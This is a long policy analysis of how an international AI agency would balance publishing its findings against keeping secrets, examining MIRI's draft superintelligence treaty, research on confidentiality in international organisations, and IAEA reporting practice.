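# Public disclosure and confidentiality in an international AI regime

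## Why publish findings, and why keep information confidential

An international AI regime consists of the rules that states agree on for AI development and the bodies that check whether companies and governments comply. Some proposals include an agency with the power to test AI systems and inspect developers. For instance, a draft treaty of September 2025 would set up an International Superintelligence Agency. Such an agency would produce review findings, which are its conclusions after testing a system or inspecting a developer. Many of the facts behind those findings would come from companies, governments and individuals who expect secrecy. The agency's staff would probably work under a confidentiality duty, a legal obligation not to reveal what they learn in their work.

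Suppose that the agency tests a new model and finds that it can guide a person with little training through making a dangerous virus. The company replies that the result is a fluke. The inspectors know it is not, because they compared copies of the model saved at different stages of training and found that the ability appeared just after the company introduced a new training method. That comparison is the agency's best evidence, but publishing it would show every competitor what the method is and how well it works. If the agency publishes the finding without the comparison, readers must decide whether to believe the agency or the company. If it publishes nothing, the people whom the virus could harm get no warning.

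### Four kinds of sensitive information

The training method in this case is an industrial secret, or trade secret, which is commercially valuable information that a company keeps from its competitors. The company bears the loss if the information gets out. Outsiders cannot easily tell how large that loss would be, so they also cannot easily tell a real secret from an excuse. *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, describes a trade dispute over shipbuilding in which South Korea withheld data on input costs, saying that release would hurt its shipyards. The data were essential to settling the case, and the European Union, the other party, could not work out whether South Korea was protecting its firms or hiding a breach of the rules.

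Most state secrets concern intelligence, and disclosure usually does damage by revealing how a government found something out. When Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders learned that they were being watched and had the chance to scatter the evidence, so the release damaged prosecutions it might have helped. The United States published its photographs of Soviet missiles during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the CIA complained in a 1963 memorandum that the Soviets "will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". A government that learned of a hidden AI training project by intercepting messages would run the same risk by announcing it.

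Hazardous information is information that could help someone cause serious harm, whether or not it has commercial value. In the opening case, it includes the questions that got the model to produce the virus instructions. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for national databases of advanced models, warns that the results of capability tests and risk assessments could show malicious actors how to misuse a model or get round its safeguards. It also classes the locations of data centres and the names of people with access to a model as hazardous, because both are targets for sabotage or theft. Carnegie and Carson define sensitive information as information whose spread harms whoever discloses it. Hazardous information does not fit that definition well, because a company could release it and lose nothing while strangers are harmed. An agency therefore cannot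 decide whether to publish it on the basis of the company's consent alone.

Informants' identities should be kept confidential to protect the informants themselves. A spy exposed by a disclosure may face expulsion, prison or death, while an employee who reports on an AI company more plausibly risks losing a job and a career. Leaving out the informant's name is often not enough. If a report describes a meeting that only five people attended, the company can narrow its search to those five.

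A single page of an inspection file could contain all of this. Consolidated information is information from states, companies, inspections and informants that one office has combined. It would be worth more to a thief than the files of any single supplier.

### Who gets to know

Information can be disclosed to the agency, its member states or the public. A company may let inspectors see its training method but still object strongly to the agency passing the details to governments. In AI, sharing information with member states may cause most of the harm, even though it stops short of publication, because those states would include the home governments of the company's competitors. An informant may most fear disclosure to their own government.

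States face the same difficulty with intelligence, because sharing it only with friends protects the source but persuades too few other states. Carnegie and Carson give a hypothetical example in a 2018 draft of their theory chapter. It involves the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The American government wants the IAEA's board to act against some country. It might trust the United Kingdom and Australia with the raw intelligence, but it also needs votes from members it would not show the intelligence to, such as Ghana and Estonia.

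Existing registers often show different information to different audiences. The European Union's chemicals register publishes a substance's classification and labelling but keeps its full composition and manufacturing process confidential. McKernon and colleagues recommend stricter limits for AI, at least at first. Approved government officials would see the entries, and everyone else could check only whether a developer had registered a given model. This would protect secrets well, but a citizen who looked up the virus-writing model from the opening example would learn only that it was registered.

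### Reasons to publish

One reason to publish findings is to gain public consent, since an agency that could delay or forbid a model would hold power over people who never elected it. *The Strange Case of Florence Hartmann* (The American Interest, 2009), an essay on the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, argued that an international court must make the logic and effect of its rulings available to be acceptable to democratic publics. The parallel with an AI agency is imperfect because a court can usually explain its reading of the law without revealing secrets, whereas the agency's reasoning would consist largely of technical evidence.

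Publication also lets outsiders check the agency's work. Inspectors can design a bad test, misread the results of a good one, or come under pressure from a powerful member. Independent researchers can catch the resulting errors only if they see how the agency reached its conclusion. This reason for publishing requires the most disclosure, because the agency must release its evidence and method as well as its conclusion.

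Another reason to publish findings is to put pressure on violators. Scholars of international organisations have long held that publicity damages a violator's reputation and gives campaigners at home and abroad evidence to use against it. Carnegie and Carson dispute this in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*. They argue that publicity can weaken a set of rules by showing how many states are breaking them and by making each violation look more threatening to the states that comply. On their account, enforcers who understand this danger publicise violations selectively. If they are right, an AI agency that announced every breach might convince each government that its rivals were cheating and that restraint was foolish.

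Finally, people at risk need warning. A company that makes DNA to order could tighten its screening if it knew that a model now helped with a particular kind of virus, and a hospital could prepare. Neither needs to know how the developer trained the model. But a public warning also reaches people who want to misuse the model's ability, so there is a case for telling defenders first and everyone else later.

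The benefits of openness are less certain than its advocates tend to assume. According to *Book Review* (2014), a summary of *Transparency in International Law*, the volume's co-editor Anne Peters sees a trend towards more transparency in international governance but finds that the principle has become hard law only in some areas. She calls the effectiveness of existing transparency requirements an open question and thinks a proper cost-benefit calculation may be impossible.

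### Releasing part of the information

Organisations have a few standard ways to publish some information while withholding the rest. They can redact a report, removing specific passages before its release. They can publish aggregated figures, which combine data so that no one can identify a single company or state, though this works poorly when only a few companies build the most capable models. Under originator control, whoever provided the information must agree before anyone passes it on. An agency that learned of a dangerous model from one state's intelligence service might then need that state's permission even to tell the agency's other members.

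Redaction and aggregation sometimes solve the opening problem, but Carnegie and Carson see two weaknesses in them. First, the sensitive details are often the decisive ones. The judgment in a trade dispute may depend on one firm's balance sheet or supplier contracts, and a total for the whole industry proves little. Second, removing details makes a claim less credible. A government that accuses a rival, or a company that declares itself innocent, has an interest in the outcome, so an audience that receives only the conclusion has good reason to suspect manipulation.

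### The disclosure dilemma

Carnegie and Carson build their theory on this point in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), an article on nuclear intelligence, and extend it in the book. A party that knows something about whether others are keeping the rules weighs what they call the incrimination benefit against the adaptation cost. The incrimination benefit is the political gain from exposing a violator or clearing one's own name. The adaptation cost is the harm that follows when others change their behaviour in response, as when the target of surveillance moves its site underground or a competitor copies the design. A disclosure dilemma arises only when both are present, because a party has no reason to speak if there is no benefit and can simply go public if there is no cost. Carnegie and Carson argue that parties facing this dilemma usually stay silent.

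An international organisation can offer another choice if it has what Carnegie and Carson call a confidentiality system: secure storage, rules that classify documents by sensitivity, limits on staff access, and penalties for leaks. The supplier gives the details only to the organisation, whose experts compare them with other sources and judge whether they are credible. The organisation then circulates its conclusion widely but keeps the details confidential. Earlier scholars had pictured international organisations as conveyor belts that spread information to everyone; for sensitive information, Carnegie and Carson prefer the image of a bank vault. Secure handling alone is not enough, because outsiders cannot inspect the evidence and have to believe that the organisation's experts are competent and neutral.

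In simplified terms, let *B* be the benefit of getting the information acted on and *C* the harm if it spreads. Going public makes sense when *B* > *C*. If the organisation leaks with probability *p*, confiding in it makes sense when *B* > *pC*, which is a much easier condition to meet when *p* is small. Secrecy therefore does not have to be perfect. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expected a few governments known for cyber espionage to get into some of the organisation's systems, but continued to use them because they still kept everyone else out.

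An organisation with inspectors can also treat a confidential submission as a tip and investigate for itself. Its own findings may be easier to publish than the tip. In an AI regime, an employee's warning could lead the agency to run its own test and publish the result without mentioning the employee.

### How they tested it

For the book, Carnegie and Carson gathered data on how 106 international organisations handle sensitive material. By their count, almost half have a confidentiality process. They then studied four fields in detail, using statistics, interviews and archives, and compared what parties disclosed before and after an organisation changed its protections.

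The nuclear study used new data on intelligence that states gave to the IAEA, and all known proliferation cases. Stronger protection of intelligence at the agency led to more sharing and to fewer suspected nuclear facilities. Before that protection improved, withholding intelligence could do harm. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries respond, but they kept the information to themselves.

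The World Trade Organization rules on trade disputes between governments, in which the sensitive material is business data. Carnegie and Carson found that reforms to protect this data led parties to supply more of it and increased trade cooperation in the industries concerned. Such data is the closest match to an AI company's industrial secrets, and the finding suggests that better protection eases commercial fears much as it eases those of intelligence services.

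The result was more qualified for the Yugoslavia and Rwanda war crimes tribunals. Carnegie and Carson report that the United States disclosed considerable evidence when it had a political interest in the prosecution, and that this led to more arrests and indictments. The United States had helped set up and fund the Yugoslav tribunal, but it refused to share its evidence against top leaders until the prosecutor's office developed procedures for protecting it. That evidence then helped bring about indictments, including that of the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević.

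The fourth body, the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, hears cases between foreign investors and host governments. Carnegie and Carson used redactions in its published reports to measure the sharing of sensitive information, reasoning that a redacted passage marks something a party told the panel but would not make public. They attribute increases in sharing and foreign investment to reforms that protected information. However, their 2018 draft also describes leaks and a crisis of legitimacy that weakened the centre's confidentiality, so the direction of change is less clear than in the other cases.

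These results agree across very different fields, which gives them some weight. One weakness of the before-and-after comparison is that the end of the Cold War could have made Washington more willing to share intelligence, however well the institutions protected it. In the same draft, Carnegie and Carson say that the end of the Cold War opened the political space for reform at the IAEA and for the tribunals. The archives and interviews help because they show officials worrying about exposure, but they cannot completely separate the effect of better protection from that of the end of the Cold War.

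A larger difficulty in applying the findings to AI is that the theory explains why parties disclose information about others, or facts that help their own defence, but not why they would incriminate themselves. Carnegie and Carson say that a party with self-incriminating information faces no dilemma and keeps quiet. The company in the opening example is in that position. Reliable confidentiality might persuade a rival's government or a worried employee to come forward, and it would make inspection less harmful to the company, but it would give the company no reason to volunteer the bad news. The agency would need a right to inspect to get that information, and Carnegie and Carson note that states rarely let international organisations collect such sensitive material on their own authority.

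### The cost to transparency

Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that secrecy has drawbacks. A confidentiality system hides part of an organisation's work, which raises the risk of corruption and unaccountable judgments. In the draft, they describe outsiders as having to make a leap of faith, whereas an organisation that relies only on open information can be checked more thoroughly. Confidentiality in an AI agency would therefore hinder the outside checking that would justify trust in its findings.

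The system also gives power to those who hold the secrets. A state can supply evidence on one case and withhold it on another, and nobody can prove the omission because nobody else knows what the state has. The United States gives the IAEA more intelligence than any other country. According to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of the book in *Ethics & International Affairs*, this has led the agency to look harder at Iran and less hard at American allies such as Pakistan. Carnegie and Carson answer that an organisation can still analyse fairly whatever it receives, and that its reputation depends more on fair analysis than on a balanced supply of intelligence. That is a reasonable defence of the analysts, but the public still sees only the cases that someone chose to report. An AI agency that relied on the intelligence services of one or two leading AI powers could publish only accurate findings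 and still give a lopsided picture of who was breaking the rules.

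## A draft superintelligence treaty with a secrecy duty and a power to publish

In September 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* online. The treaty would ban the development of artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its drafters say they are not policymakers or well versed in international law, and they call their numbers guesses. In the revised text, published that November as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a short guide from May, still refers readers to the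 November version. The treaty is a sketch and is likely to have gaps, but it puts a confidentiality duty and a power to publish into one document, in language definite enough to test.

### What the agency would know

In the September draft, the International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) has a technical staff under a Director-General. An Executive Council of fifteen states oversees the staff. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council always have seats, and the other ten seats go to elected states. The central rule limits the computation used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Governments would have to forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used. Below 10²² FLOP, developers could train models without restriction.

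Between those limits, a government must report each run in advance. It must hand over the training code, give ISIA staff supervised access to the data, and supply copies of the model on request. Every ninety days it must update a register of its larger chip clusters, with their locations and, where available, serial numbers. The agency would also get information from national intelligence services, employees who report violations, auditors placed inside high-risk organisations, and interviews with researchers. Within a few years it would hold the training code of every developer working in the monitored range and the locations of nearly all the large chip clusters in its member states.

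### The duties of secrecy

MIRI's *Article X* assigns the job of receiving intelligence to an Information Consolidation division, which must "take precautions to protect" business secrets, state secrets and other confidential information it receives. This duty is weaker than a ban on disclosure, and it binds only that division, while the staff who test models would presumably work in another, called Technical Reviews. In the commentary, MIRI wants the whole agency to keep what it collects in the strictest confidence, so that intelligence services can accept the risk to their methods. That promise isn't in the treaty itself, where a government deciding whether to hand over intercepted messages would look for it.

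The draft protects informants more firmly. It covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who in good faith give credible evidence to the ISIA or a member state, along with family members and close associates whom the disclosure puts at risk. It voids contracts that would silence them and obliges states to offer them asylum or humanitarian protection. The agency and its members may reveal an informant's identity only when "strictly necessary" and with protective measures in place, and revealing it without authorisation violates the treaty.

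For that violation, Article XI gives the Council measures to use against states: more monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions and, at the extreme, a recommendation that other states take forcible action. None of these suits an ISIA official who leaks an informant's name. The draft also protects only informants who tell the agency or a government, so an engineer who takes the same evidence to a newspaper falls outside the definition.

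Article X also governs challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites at short notice. If a majority of the Council approves one, the state concerned must open the site within 24 hours. Inspectors must take "absolute care" to protect the inspected state's sensitive information and may pass to the Council only what is "pertinent to the treaty". The clause does not mention the company that owns the site. The pertinence requirement also gives weak protection, because a training method is itself pertinent if inspectors suspect it is forbidden. An American company's industrial secret could therefore reach the Chinese and Russian members of the Council without anyone breaking a rule.

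Article IX, which covers checks on banned research, has a similar limit. The agency's Research Controls division may interview researchers, track their jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors in organisations. It compiles reports for the Council, keeping "as much sensitive information confidential as possible" to protect individuals and member states, but the article makes no provision for a public version. In the notes, MIRI suggests that the division might borrow originator control from intelligence-sharing agreements, and acknowledges that this rule can keep information even from oversight bodies. No article of the treaty contains the rule.

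Article IV contains the strictest secrecy clause. The ISIA "will not share information about declared training runs" unless it finds that a run violates the treaty. In that case it must give all member states enough information to judge for themselves, but the clause does not provide for a public announcement.

### The powers to publish

Only one clause requires publication, and it binds states rather than the agency. Article XII allows a state with credible evidence of a forbidden AI project to take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to seizing chips and military strikes. The state must issue a public statement when it begins these actions, or as soon as security permits. The statement must explain the protective purpose, identify the targeted activities and assets, set out the conditions for stopping, and commit the state to stop once they are met.

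The attacking state does not have to publish its evidence. After a strike on a data centre, the public would know which building the state had hit and what it believed was happening there, but could not judge whether that belief was sound. The Council would review whether the strike was necessary and proportionate and report to the conference of member states, but it would not have to publish the review.

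Article XIII lets the ISIA require evaluations of models from declared training runs so that it can learn whether its limits need revising. The ISIA may tell officials of member states which tests it is running, and it "may provide a summary of the test results". The draft does not specify who receives the summary, though the context suggests the same officials. Member states get no access to a model they did not train unless its owner agrees.

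The last paragraph of MIRI's *Article XIII* goes much further and contains the draft's only general power to inform the public. It lets the ISIA share "detailed information with Parties or the public" whenever the Director-General believes this "may be necessary" to make human extinction from advanced AI less likely.

MIRI cites the 1991 START I nuclear treaty as a precedent for the tests. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the treaty required a state testing a missile to hand over tapes of all the telemetry, or flight data, that the missile broadcast. However, the annex in the US State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information* included a form of originator control: only the state that had supplied the data could release it to the public, unless the parties agreed otherwise.

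### How far the power reaches

The wording leaves open whether the Director-General could publish consolidated information or only test results. The article's title, "ISIA Reviews", supports the narrow reading, and everything before the last paragraph concerns evaluations. But the phrase "detailed information" is unrestricted, and lawyers read a treaty's words in light of its purpose. A treaty against extinction makes more sense if the head of its agency can warn about any cause of extinction. The commentary also favours the broad reading. MIRI describes an "inherent tension" between public disclosure and the provisions of Article X, which would be much weaker if the power covered only the agency's own test scores.

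The choice matters most when the danger is a secret project. Suppose an intelligence service tells the ISIA about a hidden cluster running a training job far above the limit. On the narrow reading, the Director-General could publish the results of testing a small, compliant model but could not warn anyone outside the agency's confidential channels about the hidden cluster. On the broad reading, every intelligence service must allow for the chance that one official will publish what it supplied. Carnegie and Carson found that states share more when an organisation protects their secrets better, so the agency would probably receive fewer tips under the broad reading. A redraft could reduce the problem by letting the Director-General publish conclusions based on consolidated information while withholding the underlying material.

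Even publishing test results conflicts with Article IV. The tests cover models from declared runs, and Article IV bars the agency from sharing information about those runs unless it finds a violation. A report that a model is unexpectedly capable for its size is information about the run that produced it. The drafters presumably meant Article XIII as an exception, but they did not write that into the treaty, and no clause ranks one article above the other.

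The threshold for using the power is low. The Director-General need only believe that disclosure "may be" necessary, and any reduction in the chance of extinction would count. Disclosing informants' names requires strict necessity, which suggests that the names would stay protected even if the Director-General published the rest of a file. For other information, Article XIII does not require the Director-General to weigh the damage to a supplier, or to try telling governments before telling the public.

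The power is also limited to extinction threats. The virus-writing model in the opening example might help someone kill a million people without threatening human survival. If so, Article XIII would give the Director-General no authority to warn hospitals or companies that make DNA to order. Using the power is optional, so a Director-General who learned of a mortal danger and kept quiet would break no rule in the draft.

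### Who could stop a publication

Article XIII does not require the Director-General to consult anyone before publishing. Neither a company nor a state that had supplied intelligence would have a right to advance notice, so neither would have a guaranteed chance to correct a mistake or ask for a redaction. This is hard to reconcile with originator control, since the agency cannot promise a supplier the final decision on publication and also leave that decision to the Director-General. The agency might make such a promise to a particular intelligence service in a separate agreement, but then the power to publish would apply only to suppliers that had not negotiated the same terms.

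The draft's only express appeal is for governments that have waited too long for approval of a training run. Article XI lets a member state raise concerns about how others carry out the treaty, but its procedure and penalties are written for cases against another state. A company has no standing under either provision, and nobody can appeal a decision not to publish.

An appeal after publication would come too late for the supplier. A short pause before release, during which the company or state could object, would be a more useful safeguard. The draft already sets short deadlines elsewhere. A state has 36 hours to acknowledge another's complaint and five days to answer it. A pause of similar length would fit the rest of the text, with an exception for emergencies, when delay is dangerous.

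The Council's one clear means of control is its power to recall the Director-General by a two-thirds vote, which takes ten votes if all fifteen members vote. A recall cannot make a published secret confidential again, but the Council could influence the decision beforehand, because a Director-General who hopes for a second four-year term has reason to avoid offending the members who decide on it. That might discourage a reckless release, but it might also discourage a justified one that embarrassed powerful governments. It is unclear whether a simple majority could order the Director-General in advance not to publish, because the Council has a general duty to oversee the technical staff, but Article XIII leaves this judgment to the Director-General.

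The draft sets stricter rules for changing the training limits than for publishing. In an emergency the Director-General can lower a limit at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Publication does not require the Council's approval, even though a mistaken publication could never be reversed, while the Council could easily reverse a mistaken limit.

### The November version

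In the revised text, a Coalition Technical Body (CTB) replaces the ISIA. The Executive Council shrinks to two members, the United States and China, which may agree to add others. The power to publish is the same except for the agency's name, but the rules around it are very different.

Article IV now obliges the CTB to share information about declared training runs with the American and Chinese governments. A new paragraph in Article X requires the CTB to give them all the information it receives or generates, and adds that it "does not filter or withhold information" from them. The duty to protect commercial and state secrets remains almost word for word. Under these clauses, the two states with the strongest AI industries would see all of the CTB's information, while secrets would be kept from the public, companies and every other government.

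The reason for the change is that Scher and colleagues believe neither power would trust an international body's conclusions, so each runs its own verification effort with the CTB's data. American and Chinese inspectors must both give written approval at the training site before any monitored run can start, and they may not remove data or storage devices. Scher and colleagues list the risk that verification will leak sensitive information as one of the agreement's drawbacks. This is a reasonable bargain between two rivals, since each opens its own developers to inspection in return for inspecting the other's.

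Other countries make the same sacrifice but get less in return. A French developer's reports to the CTB would go to Washington and Beijing, but France would have no right to see American or Chinese files. The Council may invite selected states to its discussions and show them relevant material, but it does not have to.

Informants would be in the worst position. If a Chinese engineer told the CTB about an undeclared state-run data centre, one paragraph of Article X would protect the engineer's identity, but another would require the CTB to pass the report to the Chinese government unfiltered. An American engineer reporting on an American military project would face the same contradiction. The draft retains an anonymous reporting channel, which helps because the CTB cannot pass on a name it does not have, although the details of a report could still identify its author.

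The change would also discourage intelligence services from sharing evidence with the CTB. States confide in an organisation because it is unlikely to leak, but the CTB would have to give China any evidence the United States provided about a Chinese project. The United States would do better to keep its best evidence for its own verification effort, which the agreement allows because it does not require states to share their intelligence. The CTB would then receive mainly evidence that each power did not mind the other seeing.

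The draft also contradicts itself on access to models. The CTB can demand copies of a model during training, and it must pass on everything it receives that bears on compliance. But Article XIII denies states access to models they did not train. Article XIII's more specific rule would probably prevail, but a developer whose most valuable asset was at stake would want the treaty to settle the question.

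The two governments also gain control over publication, because each Council member can veto decisions of the CTB, presumably including a decision to publish. The United States or China could therefore block a warning about one of its own companies. But the Director-General has no duty to notify the Council first, so a determined one could publish before either government had a chance to object. Dismissing the Director-General afterward would be harder in one respect than under the September draft, because the Council acts by consensus and both governments would have to agree to a recall. A Director-General who exposed a Chinese violation might keep the job with American support, though reappointment would also require both governments.

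In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe how the United States and China might build up to such an agreement, presenting the path as hypothetical rather than as a recommendation. In the first stage, governments make "limited public disclosures to highlight emerging risks". In the second, the two countries exchange confidential annual reports on the capabilities and hardware of their most consequential AI systems, but not their algorithms. Most of the additional information at that stage would therefore go to governments rather than to the public.

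### A hypothetical case: a tenfold gain in efficiency

Suppose that, under the September draft, a developer declares a training run of 5×10²² FLOP. The ISIA tests the finished model and finds that it matches models from a year earlier that needed ten times as much computation (5×10²³ FLOP). All of these runs were legal, but the treaty's limits are based on the assumption that the amount of computation is a fair guide to capability.

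Some gain would be normal. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. On that trend, the older result would now take about 1.7×10²³ FLOP, which leaves a further reduction of more than threefold unexplained. The developer has therefore made about two years of progress in one. The treaty bans most of the research that drives the trend, so the agency should have expected far less progress.

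The finding would also weaken the rules on chips. Governments must place a cluster in a monitored facility only if it exceeds the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100 AI chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, by Scher and colleagues' estimate, could perform 10²² FLOP in a little over a week. Training one of the older models on them would have taken a year, but the new method would take about five weeks. The agency could respond in several ways, each of which would reveal a different amount about the finding.

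| Response | What it would reveal | What it would keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the training limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP | The agency thinks training has become more dangerous, perhaps about tenfold | The reason, the developer and the method |
| Publish a summary of the test results | A model matched older ones with a tenth of the arithmetic | The method and, if there are enough similar runs, the developer |
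| Publish a detailed report | The scores on each test, the comparison between models and the training method | Little beyond the model itself |

Lowering the limit would protect the secret best. Developers have to know the limit to obey it, so the change would be public, but the Director-General would not have to explain it. If the size of the cut revealed too much, the agency could lower the limit thirtyfold instead of tenfold, though this would outlaw more runs that were probably harmless. A company planning a run of 3×10²³ FLOP would have to cancel it without learning why, and its government might suspect that a rival had arranged the change. The Council would have to decide within thirty days whether to keep the new limit, and its members would probably demand to see the evidence.

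A summary would give the company and the public a reason they could not check. They could not rule out that the new model had seen the test questions during training, or that the older models were unusually inefficient. Every competitor would also learn from the summary that a tenfold gain is possible, which would help them decide whether to pursue it. If only one developer had declared a run of about 5×10²² FLOP, other companies might guess where to look.

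A detailed report would let independent researchers look for those errors. It would also reveal the company's industrial secret and give the method to anyone with sixteen suitable chips. Since the method makes it easier to train powerful models without the agency noticing, publishing it would probably increase the danger the treaty exists to prevent. The Director-General could then hardly claim that Article XIII authorised the release. Article VIII also weighs against publication, because it forbids member states to publish banned research. That ban does not bind the ISIA, but an ISIA report would spread information that governments had a duty to suppress.

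The agency could also redact the report, publishing the test scores and the estimate of arithmetic but not the code or the method. Researchers could then check whether the comparison between the models was fair, though they could not confirm what had caused the improvement. This seems the best compromise in this case. Article XIII would allow redaction but contains no guidance on choosing between it and the other options.

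Under the November version, the American and Chinese governments would receive the complete file regardless of what the public learned. That version also restricts monitored runs to techniques on an approved list, so the CTB could respond by removing the technique responsible. But developers need the list to comply with it, so removing the technique would show them exactly which one had worked, whereas lowering the limit would reveal less.

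### The authors' reply

The drafters acknowledge the conflict between publishing and protecting secrets, and in both versions they cite the same precedent in response. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency forbids its Director General and staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information learned through their official duties. MIRI says the agency's rule "has not prevented it from publishing regular and detailed reports" on major nuclear developments and their implications for global security. If the comparison is sound, an AI agency could publish often under a strict duty of secrecy, even though the treaty leaves unclear how that duty relates to the power to publish. Whether the comparison is sound depends on what the nuclear agency's reports contain and who agreed to their release.

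## The International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA sends inspectors to nuclear sites to measure material, compare buildings with their declared designs and take samples. This work is called safeguards. A Board of Governors of 35 member states supervises the agency, and a Director General, currently Rafael Grossi, runs its staff. Inspectors see equipment that companies want to hide from competitors and learn where governments keep dangerous material, so the agency has had a confidentiality duty since its founding. MIRI maintains that this duty has not stopped the agency from publishing detailed reports. That is true of several kinds of report, but they reach the public by different routes, and the Director General does not decide whether to publish the most revealing ones.

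### The secrecy rules

Article VII.F of the IAEA's Statute, which opened for signature in 1956, bans the Director General and staff from disclosing industrial secrets and other confidential information, "subject to their responsibilities to the Agency". That qualification must permit some disclosure, since inspectors could not do their job if they could tell nobody about missing uranium. Under Article XII.C, inspectors report a violation to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds that a violation has occurred, it must inform all member states, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

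The exception more naturally covers duties that the Statute or the Board has assigned than a public warning by the Director General. Article VII.B places the Director General "under the authority of and subject to the control of" the Board, and Article XII.C gives the Board the job of telling others about a violation. A Director General might argue that the exception permits a warning because a responsibility to the agency includes a responsibility to prevent nuclear war, but these articles make that reading strained.

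Article VII.F also applies only to individuals, so no official breaks the rule if the Board votes to publish a report. The restrictions on the agency itself are in the agreements it signs with each inspected state. Most follow INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's template from the early 1970s for safeguards agreements with members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

Paragraph 5 of the template requires the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. It bars the agency from publishing what it learns or passing it to any state, organisation or person, except that the Board and the safeguards staff may receive specific information as far as their work requires. The agency may publish only "summarized information" on nuclear material, and only if the Board decides to do so and "the States directly concerned agree". The Director General's consent is not required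 and cannot replace that of the Board or the inspected state.

Other rules add to this protection. In 1997 the Board adopted procedures for confidential safeguards information, which Iran described in a letter that the agency circulated as IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). By Iran's account, a state can ask the agency to classify a document as confidential, and the agency may not declassify it without that state's consent, an arrangement known as originator control. The letter also quotes a staff regulation that lets officials reveal unpublished information with the Director General's authorisation. This is the closest these rules come to giving one person the power to release information, but the regulation governs employees' duties to the agency and cannot cancel a promise that the agency has made to a state in a treaty.

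Under paragraph 8 of the template, a state can require inspectors to study its most sensitive designs on its own premises, so that no copy goes to the agency's headquarters in Vienna. MIRI's September draft has no such provision for training code, which governments would have to hand over.

Companies depend on their governments for this protection, because the IAEA's agreements are with states. In the United States, a nuclear company that wants special treatment for a document must identify the relevant part and give full reasons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then weighs the company's competitive position against the American promise to cooperate with the IAEA.

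The IAEA Statute does not make it a crime for staff to leak information, although MIRI's notes describe them as facing criminal penalties for doing so. Article XV grants staff the legal immunities they need to work independently. A prosecution would depend on a country's own laws, and the agency would probably have to waive immunity.

### What the agency publishes

The agency's reports differ in where the facts come from and in who reads them first.

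| Report | Source of the facts | First readers | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology reviews | Open literature and information that states volunteer | Everyone | The whole text |
| Safeguards Statement | Inspections and other information on all states with safeguards agreements | The Board | Overall conclusions, once the Board authorises release |
| Safeguards Implementation Report | The same | The Board and other member states | Officially, only the Statement and its background |
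| Country reports | Inspections, letters between the agency and the state, satellite images | The Board, and for Iran also the Security Council | The whole text, if the Board lifts the restriction |

Technology reviews cover topics such as new reactor designs, fuel supply and nuclear medicine. They come under Article VIII of the Statute, which requires the agency to collect and make available the information that members choose to share on peaceful uses. MIRI's phrase "major developments in its associated field" fits these reviews best. The claim is correct for them but proves little, because the material is already open and the agency has nothing to keep confidential. An AI agency could likewise publish a survey of open research without exposing anyone's training method.

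The Safeguards Statement comes from the confidential work. The IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* describes how staff reach a conclusion each year for every state with an agreement in force. They must first carry out enough inspections, evaluate all the information they hold on the state and follow up any anomalies. They report the results to the Board in the Safeguards Implementation Report. In the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (2015) and *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), the staff asked the Board to take note of the whole report but to authorise the release of only the Statement and some background. Both full reports are nevertheless on the website Arms Control Law.

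Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, explained the difference between the two documents in a 2017 paper for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group. The Statement gives the public overall conclusions. The restricted report also covers whether inspectors met their own goals, where they ran into problems and how they used their resources. The public can therefore learn that the agency found no sign of diversion in a country, but not how thoroughly it checked.

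The public version still contains some awkward facts. In the Statement released in June 2024, the IAEA (2024) conceded that its ability to reach a credible conclusion about certain states is "significantly affected". These states still use an old form of agreement, intended for countries with very little nuclear material, that does not require them to file an initial report on their material and suspends the agency's right to carry out checks there.

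### How a country report becomes public

Country reports are the best evidence for MIRI's claim, and those on Iran are the most detailed. Grossi sent one, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*, to the Board and the Security Council on 4 June 2026 (IAEA, 2026). Its first page was marked "For official use only". The Board derestricted the report at a meeting six days later, so anyone can now read it.

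The report puts Iran's stock of enriched uranium at 9,874.9 kilograms on the day Israel began bombing its nuclear sites in June 2025. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, and weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of that. The report also names 22 declared facilities and recounts the agency's correspondence with Tehran month by month.

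The Board had asked for much of this detail in a November 2025 resolution, which requested the locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels of the uranium, along with an inventory of centrifuges, the machines that enrich it. The Board later decided that the public could read the details.

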